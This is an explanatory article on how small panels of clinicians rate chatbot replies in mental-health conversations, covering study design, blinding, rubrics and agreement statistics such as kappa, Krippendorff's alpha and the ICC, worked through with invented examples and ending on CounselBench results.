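# How reliable are small expert panels that rate AI counselling?

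## How professionals rate AI counselling

In research on AI counselling, an expert panel is a small group of mental-health professionals who read a chatbot's replies to people in distress and score them for qualities such as empathy and safety. Researchers use panels to compare chatbots, and AI companies use them to check whether a new model handles sensitive conversations better than the old one. Most panels are very small. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people scored the output of large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on health matters. By their counts, 47 of the studies used five raters or fewer, and 22 of those used only one or two. Whether so few people can produce stable ratings depends a good deal on choices researchers make before scoring begins.

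### Why researchers ask clinicians

No laboratory test can distinguish a good counselling reply from a bad one. Psychiatry has few such tests even for its own diagnoses. Jafari, Rust and colleagues note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) that biological measures mostly serve to rule out other explanations or to guide treatment. Clinicians rely on what patients report, how patients behave and what other clinicians think. Software can compare a chatbot's wording with a reference answer, but two good replies to the same person may share few words. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of LLMs in online counselling, notes that such comparisons often miss the nuances of mental-health language.

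Researchers could instead wait to see whether users get better, but this takes months and many participants. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, for example, reports a randomised trial of a self-guided online therapy for depression in which one group received AI-written feedback. The researchers measured symptoms at week 7 and month 3 with the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. At month 3, the group with AI feedback scored 0.47 points lower than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 points lower to 0.18 higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would not have shown which of the AI's messages had helped.

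Few studies follow real users. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, found 66 studies of general-purpose LLMs in mental health care, of which 37 used invented cases or simulations and only 7 collected data as people used the systems. Researchers use expert scores in place of data from real users. These scores are quick to collect and apply to particular replies, but the clinicians who give them have to guess how a reply would affect a person they never meet.

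### From a user's message to a score

In an invented example of the kind of exchange a rating study might use, a user writes, "I've stopped answering my friends. Honestly, they're better off without me." The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry things feel so heavy. Pulling away is common when you're worn out, and it doesn't mean your friends want you gone. Could you message one of them tonight? A counsellor could help too." The reply is warm and encourages the user to contact other people, but it does not ask about suicidal thoughts, which the user's second sentence may hint at.

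The researchers first need messages like this one. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous posts. Forum posts show what people actually ask, but researchers have little control over their content. Jafari and colleagues wrote their own messages so that they could vary how severe the problem was and how openly the imaginary user described it. For longer exchanges, a second LLM can play the user. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test an automated safety evaluation called VERA-MH. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, and LLMs acted them out in 90 conversations with chatbots. Clinicians typically found the simulated users "mostly realistic" as people with mental-health concerns and "somewhat realistic" in how they wrote.

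A chatbot can answer the same message differently on different days, or draw on its memory of earlier chats, so researchers have to collect its replies carefully. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* compared three chatbots. The researchers pasted each scenario word for word into a new conversation, switched off memory where they could and kept only the first complete response. They repeated the process three days later to see how closely the second round matched the first.

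Next comes blinding, which means hiding from raters where a reply came from. Raters who distrust AI may mark a reply down once they know a machine wrote it, and a rater with a favourite chatbot may do the reverse. Researchers strip out names, give each reply a random code and shuffle the order. They differ in how much they tell the raters:

- The psychiatrists in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) knew that LLMs had written everything, but not which LLM had written what.
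- Li and colleagues did not mention AI to their raters at all.
- In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three psychologists heard a cover story: they were rating the work of trainees. In fact an AI system had produced 72 of the 90 treatment plans and experts the other 18.

Blinding can fail without anyone noticing, because chatbots have recognisable habits of style. *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its five psychiatrists may have guessed where the texts came from, and that nobody asked them afterwards. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, a review in a neighbouring field, found that 14 of 24 studies were not blinded or did not report blinding.

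The raters then need a rubric, the written scales and definitions that tell them what to score. Five-point scales are the most common format in Yang and colleagues' review, and researchers often write the rubric themselves for the study at hand. For the invented reply, a simple rubric might ask for empathy, safety and overall quality, each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Three raters could plausibly score it like this:

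| | Empathy | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater C | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

All the raters found the reply kind. On safety, rater A gave it credit for mentioning friends and a counsellor, while raters B and C marked it down for leaving out a question.

A rubric can also have raters record observable behaviour, as VERA-MH's does. Its raters fill in a form of 30 specific items, and their answers determine a category on each of five dimensions. The categories are "best practice", "suboptimal" (flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone), "high potential for harm", and a fourth for conversations in which the user shows no sign of risk. The worst behaviour found determines the category. One dimension covers whether the chatbot asks a clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when the user's words call for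 one. On that dimension the invented reply falls into "high potential for harm", provided the rater takes "better off without me" as a sign of possible risk. This format leaves less room for disagreement, since all three raters can see that the chatbot asked no question, but they may still differ on whether it should have. Categories are also of little use for rating how warm a reply is, and a numeric scale is better suited to that.

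Good studies test the rubric and train the raters before scoring starts, because raters who don't know what separates a 3 from a 4 have to rely on personal experience. Li and colleagues ran three pilot rounds with eight participants, found that some experts felt unsure about medical advice and factual accuracy, and added an "I am not sure" option for both. Jafari and colleagues held a 90-minute calibration session in which the raters discussed the scales, scored practice examples and talked through their differences. The psychologists who heard the trainee story got written instructions but no practice round. Yang and colleagues found studies that named poor training and trouble telling neighbouring scores apart as limitations.

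Finally, the researchers combine the scores. Li and colleagues averaged them. Bentley and colleagues took the category that at least two of three clinicians had chosen, and used the psychologist's rating if all three differed. The choice of rule can change the result. The invented reply's mean safety score of 2.7 suggests a middling answer, though none of the three raters thought it was one. A majority rule gives 2, which leaves out rater A's view.

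### Who scores what

In a crossed design, every rater scores every item, where an item is anything that gets its own score. Jafari and colleagues used this design, with three psychiatrists each rating all 360 replies on eight scales, for a total of 8,640 scores. The advantage is that a harsh rater lowers the scores of every chatbot, so the comparison between chatbots stays mostly fair. The drawback is the workload, which was 2,880 scores for each psychiatrist.

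Some studies spread the work by rotating raters. Bentley and colleagues assigned three of their six clinicians to each conversation, always one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists. Li and colleagues had 100 professionals, who each took five questions. The same five raters scored all four answers to a question, three from LLMs and one from a human therapist, so those four answers can be compared fairly. Comparing answers to different questions is less fair, because a low score might mean a poor answer or strict raters.

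Some studies divide the rating unevenly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested how LLMs respond to users with delusions. Its five trained annotators each scored between 23 and 100 conversation turns, and 22 of the 180 turns had only one rater. Uneven shares can distort the results if some raters are stricter than others. If a lenient rater scored only one chatbot and a strict rater scored only another, the first chatbot would look safer even if the two were identical.

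Where the raters come from also matters. Li and colleagues hired theirs on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and checked each person's credentials. The recruits held 32 kinds of licence or degree. The six clinicians in the VERA-MH study worked for Spring Health, the company whose staff led the study. One of them had helped to write the user profiles, and the researchers left that clinician's answers out when they analysed how realistic the users were. Employees are easier to train and to keep to a common standard, but colleagues may share habits that outside clinicians do not, and their employer has a stake in the result. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, draws on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 of them helped with its mental-health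 work, some by rating replies and others by writing ideal ones or giving general advice. The obvious experts are not always clinicians. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes tests of replies about domestic abuse that used advocates who support survivors.

Readers can weigh a study's design choices only if the study reports them. The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) recommends that researchers report where their prompts came from, what standard they judged replies against, how many people judged them, who the judges were, whether they were blinded, and how the researchers chose the sample size.

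### One reply or a whole conversation

Suppose that three messages before the invented exchange, the user had mentioned giving the dog to a neighbour. People sometimes give away what they care about before a suicide attempt, so a reply that seemed kind but incomplete would now seem seriously inadequate. A rater who sees only the last message and the reply would not know about the dog. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reports that many studies still test a single message with an obvious concern, even though risk can build up over a conversation. OpenAI describes warning signs that are subtle, spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation.

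Whole conversations take longer to read, which is why Bentley and colleagues capped theirs at 20 turns or 4,000 words. A single score for a long conversation also does not show where it went wrong. *Lost in Delusion* scores one turn at a time, with up to three earlier turns as context. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used an LLM to score the same conversations both turn by turn and as a whole. The average of the turn scores closely tracked the score for the full conversation. But each turn score covered only one user message and its reply, so it could not reflect how earlier messages changed the meaning of later ones.

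Whether raters agree at all can also depend on what they are asked to rate. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, clinicians labelled the same conversations turn by turn and also applied a rubric to the final turn. Their agreement was 0.64 on the final-turn rubric and about 0.03 on the turn-by-turn labels, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had hoped to measure how replies get worse as a conversation goes on, but dropped that analysis. Judging only the last turn is also debatable, because another 13.5% of the criteria would have been marked as met if the chatbot got credit for good behaviour at any point in the conversation.

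### Three questions for one set of scores

A study's scores may be needed to answer any of three different questions, and a study large enough to answer one can be far too small to answer another. Studies nevertheless tend to present their scores as a general rating of quality.

The question "Is this reply acceptable?" is about a single reply, so the number of people who judged it is what counts. Raters of the invented reply split 4, 2 and 2 on its safety. Collecting a thousand other replies would not resolve that split, but ten more raters might. The question also needs a threshold below which a reply fails, however warm it is. *From "Help" to Helpful* describes a two-stage method for this, in which raters first use categories to screen out unsafe replies and then rank the rest.

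When the question is which system is better, the average difference between systems matters more than any individual reply, so the number of different user messages becomes important. In *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven professionals compared replies from GPT-5.2 with replies from human therapists in ten pairs, and rated the AI's replies higher on every dimension. The panel was large for this field, but ten pairs is a small sample of what people say to therapists. A twelfth rater would make the scores for those pairs more precise but add almost no information about replies to other messages.

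Estimating how often a system fails takes the most data, and the data have to resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. That is good evidence on which model is better, but it doesn't give a failure rate for everyday users, because OpenAI picks difficult test cases that are likely to draw out bad replies and says that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Sampling ordinary traffic is also hard, because the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain roughly one. Even if researchers gathered 100 typical messages of that kind, a chatbot that mishandles one in a hundred would have about a 37% chance of handling them all correctly.

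## How agreement is measured

The three raters of the invented reply scored its safety 4, 2 and 2. Only raters B and C gave the same score, so one of the three pairs agreed. Percent agreement is the average of this share over all the items in a study. It is easy to calculate but ignores the size of a disagreement, so scores of 4 and 5 count the same as scores of 1 and 5. Some researchers therefore count scores within one point of each other as agreement. On a five-point scale this standard is easy to meet, because two people picking scores at random would meet it 52% of the time.

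Percent agreement also includes agreement by chance, and the amount varies from study to study. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people choosing at random between two categories will agree on half the items, and with three categories, on a third. With five equally likely scores, they would agree on a fifth. Agreement of 60% is therefore poor for a yes-or-no question but much better for a five-point scale.

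### Correcting for chance

Kappa is a family of coefficients that subtract the agreement luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything lower gives a negative number.

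Cohen's kappa, the original version, is for two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two people sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One rater labels 30 remarks as statements and the other labels 40. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen "statement" for 12% of the remarks (0.3 × 0.4) and "request" for 42% (0.7 × 0.6), so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible, which here is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

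Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters. It takes the share of agreeing pairs on each item, as percent agreement does, and calculates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled ratings. For the 100 remarks it gives 0.34, almost the same as Cohen's kappa. The two differ more when raters use the categories at very different rates. Cohen's kappa is then higher, because it attributes part of the disagreement between a strict and a lenient rater to their different habits and discounts that part. The names cause some confusion, because Fleiss called his coefficient kappa although its chance calculation follows an older coefficient, Scott's pi. Artstein and Poesio found that studies claiming to extend Cohen's kappa to several raters often report Fleiss' version.

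In their basic forms, both coefficients count every disagreement as equally serious. This suits unordered categories, such as types of unsafe advice. Cohen also published a weighted kappa, which lets researchers set how serious each kind of disagreement is, but he defined it only for two raters.

### When one judgement is rare

OpenAI's post of October 2025 reports agreement of 71% to 77% among the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies. The figure is for a judgement with two options, whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. OpenAI described the clinicians' reliability as "fair", but the post does not name a coefficient or say what share of replies the clinicians found undesirable. That share makes a very large difference. Suppose two clinicians each judge 200 replies and agree on 75% of them:

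| | Half of judgements "desirable" | 85% of judgements "desirable" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say desirable | 75 | 145 |
| They disagree | 50 | 50 |
| Both say undesirable | 75 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.02 |

When half of the judgements are "desirable", at least one clinician objects to 125 replies and both object to 75 of them. When 85% are "desirable", at least one objects to 55 replies and both object to only 5. Percent agreement is the same in both cases, but a company that wanted to know which replies to fix would get a usable list only from the even split.

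Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, and it gets worse as the split becomes more extreme. If 95% of items belong in one category, two people who each choose that category at random 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly lower than chance would produce.

Some people dispute that kappa should fall so far, because the clinicians agreed on just as many replies in both cases. The coefficient S avoids the drop by treating all categories as equally likely. With two categories, this fixes chance agreement at 50%, so S is 0.50 for both columns of the table. Artstein and Poesio object that researchers could raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. S also doesn't show that the clinicians can't agree on the rare judgement, which is usually the one researchers are looking for in a safety review.

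Careful clinicians can still have a kappa near zero if almost none of the replies are undesirable. Suppose every reply has a correct label and each clinician mislabels about 15% of replies, independently of the other. The two will agree on about 75% of replies, whatever proportion is undesirable. If half are undesirable, their judgements identify most of the bad ones. If almost none are, nearly every objection is a mistake, and the two clinicians rarely make the same mistake. They are equally skilled in both cases, but their judgements are far less informative in the second.

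OpenAI's figures would give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians' judgements were evenly split, but between −0.14 and 0.10 if 85% of them were the same. A fairly even split is more plausible here than it would be for everyday conversations, because the clinicians were reviewing difficult ones. But without knowing the actual split, a reader can't tell whether the panel was moderately reliable or agreed about as often as it would by chance.

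### Scores on a scale

For scores from 1 to 5, a useful coefficient has to take account of distance. In this invented example, five clinicians rate the overall quality of four replies:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reply 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Reply 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Reply 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
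| Mean | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Ana always scores one point above Ben, Carla and Dan, and Eva always scores one point below them. But all five agree that reply 4 is the best, reply 1 is the worst, and replies 2 and 3 are equally good.

Five raters make ten pairs. On every reply, the three pairs among Ben, Carla and Dan match and the other seven do not, so percent agreement is 30%. The panel used 3 for eight of its 20 scores, 2 and 4 for five each, and 1 and 5 once each, which makes chance agreement 29%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.01. A reader who saw only that kappa would think these clinicians were scoring at random.

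Krippendorff's alpha gives a more sensible answer because it measures disagreement by distance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The interval version assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large, and it defines the disagreement between two scores as the square of their difference. Observed disagreement is the average of these squares over all pairs of scores given to the same reply. On each of the four replies, three pairs match, six differ by one point, and one (Ana and Eva) differs by two. The squares add up to 6 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 10, and dividing by the ten pairs gives 1.0.

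Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between all pairs of scores, whichever reply they belong to. The 20 scores in the table make 190 pairs, and the average is about 1.89. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.0/1.89, or about 0.47. Two scores for the same reply tend to be closer than two scores picked from anywhere in the table, but not dramatically closer.

Researchers can change what counts as disagreement when they calculate alpha. The nominal version treats any difference as complete disagreement, as kappa does, and gives 0.06 for this panel. The ordinal version uses only the order of the scores and measures the distance between two scores by how many of the panel's ratings lie in that range. It also gives about 0.47 here. Strictly speaking, a five-point quality scale is ordinal, since nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Tinsley and Weiss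 (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, accept interval statistics for such ratings but warn that they can distort the results if the steps are grossly unequal.

The choice between treating scores as nominal, ordinal or interval can matter more than it does for Ana's panel. In Krippendorff's example of four observers rating 12 items, alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as nominal, 0.82 if ordinal and 0.85 if interval. Seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Alpha can be calculated despite such gaps, and with any number of raters, so it is convenient for studies that divide the work unevenly. An item with only one rating, like some of the turns in *Lost in Delusion*, is left out of the calculation because there is no other rating to compare it with.

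### Absolute agreement and consistency

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, starts from the idea that a score has several ingredients. In the form that Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, use, they are

score = overall mean + reply effect + rater effect + noise

The reply effect is how much better or worse than average the reply is. The rater effect is how lenient or severe the rater is. Noise is whatever remains, including a rater's particular reaction to one reply. Ana's 5 for reply 4 is the overall mean of 3, plus 1 because the reply is better than average, plus 1 because Ana is lenient. Every score in the table breaks down this way with nothing left over, so the noise is zero.

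ICC(2,1) is the share of the variance in single raters' scores that comes from the replies:

ICC(2,1) = reply variance / (reply variance + rater variance + noise variance)

Researchers have to estimate these variances from the scores. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, the standard reference for the method, give this formula for n items and k raters:

ICC(2,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS + k × (JMS − EMS) / n)

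The three abbreviations stand for mean squares, each of which measures how much scores vary because of one source. For Ana's panel, n is 4 and k is 5.

- BMS is for differences between replies. The reply means of 2, 3, 3 and 4 lie −1, 0, 0 and 1 from the overall mean. Their squares add up to 2. Multiplying by the five raters gives 10, and dividing by n − 1, which is 3, gives 3.33.
- JMS is for differences between raters, or judges. The rater means of 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 also have squared deviations that add up to 2. Multiplying by the four replies gives 8, and dividing by k − 1, which is 4, gives 2.
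- EMS is for noise, and is 0.

The formula then gives 3.33 / (3.33 + 0 + 5 × 2 / 4) = 3.33 / 5.83, or about 0.57. This means that about 57% of the variance comes from differences between the replies and 43% from differences in how severely the raters score.

ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, so raters count as agreeing only when they give the same scores. A consistency ICC, which Shrout and Fleiss label ICC(3,1), leaves out the rater variance. Its formula is (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS), which for this panel gives 3.33 / 3.33, or 1.00. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) explains the difference using two raters' scores, x and y. Absolute agreement is how closely y equals x, while consistency is how closely y equals x plus a constant, such as the two points that always separate Eva's scores from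 Ana's.

The same 20 scores give 30% agreement, an alpha of 0.47, an ICC(2,1) of 0.57 and another ICC of 1.00. These results differ only because some raters are more severe than others. If each of Ana's scores were a point lower and each of Eva's a point higher, the five columns would be identical, percent agreement would be 100%, and all three coefficients would equal 1. Alpha is a little lower than ICC(2,1) because it pools the scores without regard to who gave them, whereas ICC(2,1) estimates the rater variance separately.

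The right form of the ICC depends on how researchers will use the scores. Tinsley and Weiss give an example in which three invented judges rate the empathy of ten counsellors on a nine-point scale. The judges put the counsellors in the same order, but their average ratings are 3, 5 and 7. The ICC is 1.00 if differences between the judges' averages don't count as error and 0.18 if they do. Tinsley and Weiss advise leaving those differences out of the error when every decision rests on the mean of the same panel's ratings, or on rankings. They advise including them when different judges rate different people, or when researchers want the results to hold for other judges using the same scale.

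The statistician John Bartko argued that consistency is never an appropriate standard for raters. Shrout and Fleiss replied with a case in which one fixed set of judges does all the rating and researchers then correlate the ratings with another measure. A judge who always scores two points low doesn't change that correlation, so counting severity as error would understate how useful the ratings are.

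Both positions can apply to AI counselling. Suppose a company treats a score of 3 as a pass. Ana would pass all four replies, Ben, Carla and Dan would each pass three, and Eva would pass one. The estimated failure rate ranges from 0% to 75% depending on which clinician the company hired, and a consistency ICC of 1.00 does not reflect this difference. But if all five clinicians rate two chatbots and the company wants to know only which is better, each clinician's severity affects both chatbots equally, so consistency is the relevant standard.

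Differences in rater severity affect even comparisons when a study rotates its raters, as *CounselBench* did. When each item has its own set of raters, Shrout and Fleiss recommend a third form, ICC(1,1), which treats both severity differences and noise as error. For Ana's panel, it would be 0.53.

A statement that "the ICC was 0.7" is therefore hard to interpret on its own. For one set of ratings, of six items by four judges, Shrout and Fleiss obtain 0.17 from ICC(1,1), 0.29 from ICC(2,1) and 0.71 from ICC(3,1). The matching forms for the average of all four judges give higher values of 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91, because averaging raters makes scores more reliable. A large gap between the agreement and consistency figures is a sign that raters differ in severity, and Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both figures whenever they do.

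### When the replies are all alike

Reliability also depends on the replies. Suppose the study had included only replies 2 and 3, which the panel thinks are equally good. The clinicians have not changed, and their scores for those two replies are the same as before, but most of the coefficients collapse:

| | All four replies | Replies 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 30% | 30% |
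| Agreement within one point | 90% | 90% |
| Interval alpha | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.57 | 0 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | undefined |

Both replies now have a mean of 3, so the reply variance, which is the numerator of ICC(2,1), is zero and ICC(2,1) falls to 0. All the variation in the scores comes from the raters. The consistency ICC becomes 0 divided by 0, since this panel has no noise either. This is an extreme case of what statisticians call restricted range, where items differ too little for raters to tell them apart. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC can come from too little variety among the items as well as from disagreement among the raters.

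Alpha is negative because observed disagreement is now slightly larger than expected disagreement, not because the raters held opposing views. Observed disagreement is still 1.0, as it was for every reply in the full table, but expected disagreement has dropped to 0.89 because the very low and very high scores have gone. Two scores for the same reply always come from different people, while a score for reply 2 and a score for reply 3 can come from the same person, and Ana gave both replies the same score. Pairs of scores across the two replies therefore differ slightly less, on average, than pairs within one reply. Alpha is 1 − 1.0/0.89, or about −0.13.

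A larger study would not fix this. If the panel scored hundreds of replies, all as good as replies 2 and 3, alpha would settle near −0.25. Krippendorff attributes values below zero to systematic disagreement or sampling error, and a steady difference in severity is systematic. Negative values occur in real panels, as they did on four of the eight scales that Jafari and colleagues gave their psychiatrists. They can mean that raters rank the replies in opposite orders or, as here, that raters apply different standards to replies that hardly vary. The coefficient alone can't distinguish the two, but each rater's mean score and the spread of the scores usually can.

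Tinsley and Weiss describe a less extreme case, in which three judges rate ten counsellors on a nine-point scale and give only 3s, 4s and 5s. The judges' scores are close together, yet the ICC is slightly below zero. The counsellors may really have been similar, or the judges may have avoided most of the scale. To find out which, Tinsley and Weiss suggest asking the same judges to rate people who are known to differ. If the ICC rises, the judges can use the scale and the original counsellors were similar.

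Studies of chatbots may have a restricted range of scores. If several recent models all write warm, competent replies and most scores are 4 or 5, the ICC can be low even when the clinicians largely agree. Adding a few obviously terrible replies will raise the ICC without making anyone a better rater. The ICC from one set of replies is therefore a poor guide to the ICC the same clinicians would get on another, and a study with a higher ICC does not necessarily have better raters.

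A low ICC still shows that the scores can't rank these particular replies. For a question about standards, such as whether replies deserve at least a 3, a measure in scale points is more informative. Jafari and colleagues report one alongside their coefficients, the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between a rater's score and the panel's mean for that reply. For Ana's panel, it is 0.4 points whether all four replies are included or only two.

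The prevalence problem is the same effect in a study with two categories. When nearly all replies are acceptable, they barely differ on the quality the clinicians are judging, so kappa falls just as the ICC does.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers usually turn a coefficient into a word such as "good" or "poor" by looking it up in a published scale. Four scales are in common use. Landis and Koch proposed one for kappa in 1977, and Krippendorff suggested another in a 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published a third in 1994, in guidelines for judging psychological tests. Koo and Li offered the fourth as a rule of thumb for clinical researchers.

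| | Used for | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff | Mainly alpha | Below 0.67 draw no conclusions, 0.67 to 0.80 tentative conclusions, above 0.80 firm conclusions |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent |
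| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |

The scales label the same value differently. An ICC of 0.45 is fair on Cicchetti's scale and poor on Koo and Li's, and a kappa of 0.45 is moderate on Landis and Koch's. An ICC of 0.80 is excellent on Cicchetti's scale but good on Koo and Li's. Researchers can therefore describe the same result in quite different terms by citing a different scale.

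None of the boundaries comes from a calculation of how often scores at that level lead to wrong decisions. Krippendorff based 0.67 and 0.80 on his own experience of content analysis, and he accepted that the right level depends on a study's methods and question. Koo and Li say there are no standard values for an acceptable ICC. Artstein and Poesio say the agreement a study needs depends on its purpose. A panel deciding whether one reply is safe enough to show to a suicidal user needs much closer agreement than a panel comparing two chatbots across hundreds of replies, where errors on individual replies partly cancel out.

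Whether agreement counts as good or poor can depend on the coefficient, the replies included and how the ratings are treated. The example panel's ICC(2,1) of 0.57 is fair on Cicchetti's scale, its consistency ICC of 1.00 is excellent, and its alpha of 0.47 is in the range where Krippendorff would draw no conclusions. Removing replies 1 and 4 lowers the same clinicians' ICC(2,1) from fair to poor. In Krippendorff's own example, alpha is 0.74 if the ratings are treated as nominal, which is enough only for tentative conclusions, and 0.85 if they are treated as interval, which is enough for firm ones.

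Every coefficient is an estimate, and in a small study it can fall in the wrong band by chance. Koo and Li therefore apply their bands to the 95% confidence interval. In one of their examples, an ICC of 0.78 has an interval from 0.72 to 0.84, so they call the reliability "moderate" to "good", even though 0.78 by itself would count as good.

Cut-offs still have some use, because they give researchers a standard to commit to before seeing the data and make it harder to present a very low figure as a success. Jafari and colleagues applied both Cicchetti's and Krippendorff's cut-offs to their psychiatrists' agreement, so readers can at least see whether the conclusion depends on which set is used.

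When a study gives a label such as "fair" without the coefficient, as OpenAI's post does, readers can't tell what range the coefficient fell in. If OpenAI was using Landis and Koch's scale, kappa was between 0.21 and 0.40, and with 75% agreement the more common judgement must have made up roughly 70% to 80% of all judgements. If it was using Cicchetti's scale, the coefficient was at least 0.40, and the judgements must have been split more evenly.

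## What panels of about five professionals have reported

Studies with several raters usually report the average of their scores. An average is more reliable than a single score because one rater's leniency partly cancels out another's severity. A formula more than a century old gives the size of the gain.

### What averaging does

Suppose that differences between replies account for a share r of the variance in single raters' scores. Severity and noise then account for the rest, 1 − r. If k raters score every reply and the researchers average the results, the differences between replies stay as large as before, but the rest shrinks to (1 − r) / k. The share that comes from the replies is now r / (r + (1 − r) / k), which simplifies to

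reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, converts ICC(2,1) into ICC(2,k). Ana's panel of five, for example, had an ICC(2,1) of 0.57, and the formula gives 0.87 for the panel's average.

A single-rater reliability of 0.27 is poor on both Cicchetti's scale and Koo and Li's. Five such raters together have a reliability of (5 × 0.27) / (1 + 4 × 0.27), or about 0.65. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 raters.

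| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 36 |
| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |

The higher figures apply only to the average of the panel's ratings. If a panel of five had a reliability of 0.65 and a company then hired one of the five to rate new replies, the reliability of that person's ratings would be 0.27.

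Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If five clinicians trained in the same school of therapy and all mark down replies that give direct advice, their average for those replies will also be too low. The formula counts any difference the raters agree on as a real difference between replies, so it can give a high reliability for an average that is wrong.

Averaging the ratings doesn't resolve disagreement among clinicians either. If a third of all clinicians would give the invented reply a 4 for safety and the rest would give it a 2, a panel of 300 would only give a more precise estimate of the mean, which is about 2.67.

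The formula assumes that extra raters would resemble the first ones and work independently. Raters who discuss their scores while rating pick up each other's mistakes, so five of them give less reliable ratings than five independent raters would.

### CounselBench

The most encouraging figures for AI counselling come from CounselBench, for which Li and colleagues collected 2,000 ratings, five for each of 400 answers. They took five questions from each of 20 topics on the CounselChat forum, including depression, grief, domestic violence and professional ethics. GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, each answered every question, and the fourth answer was the therapist's answer with the most upvotes on the forum. All the answers were under about 250 words, and each rater saw the four answers to a question side by side, in random order.

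The bottom row of this table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each scale:

| | Overall quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Factual consistency (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Judged to contain medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
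| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |
| Alpha | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 | none given |

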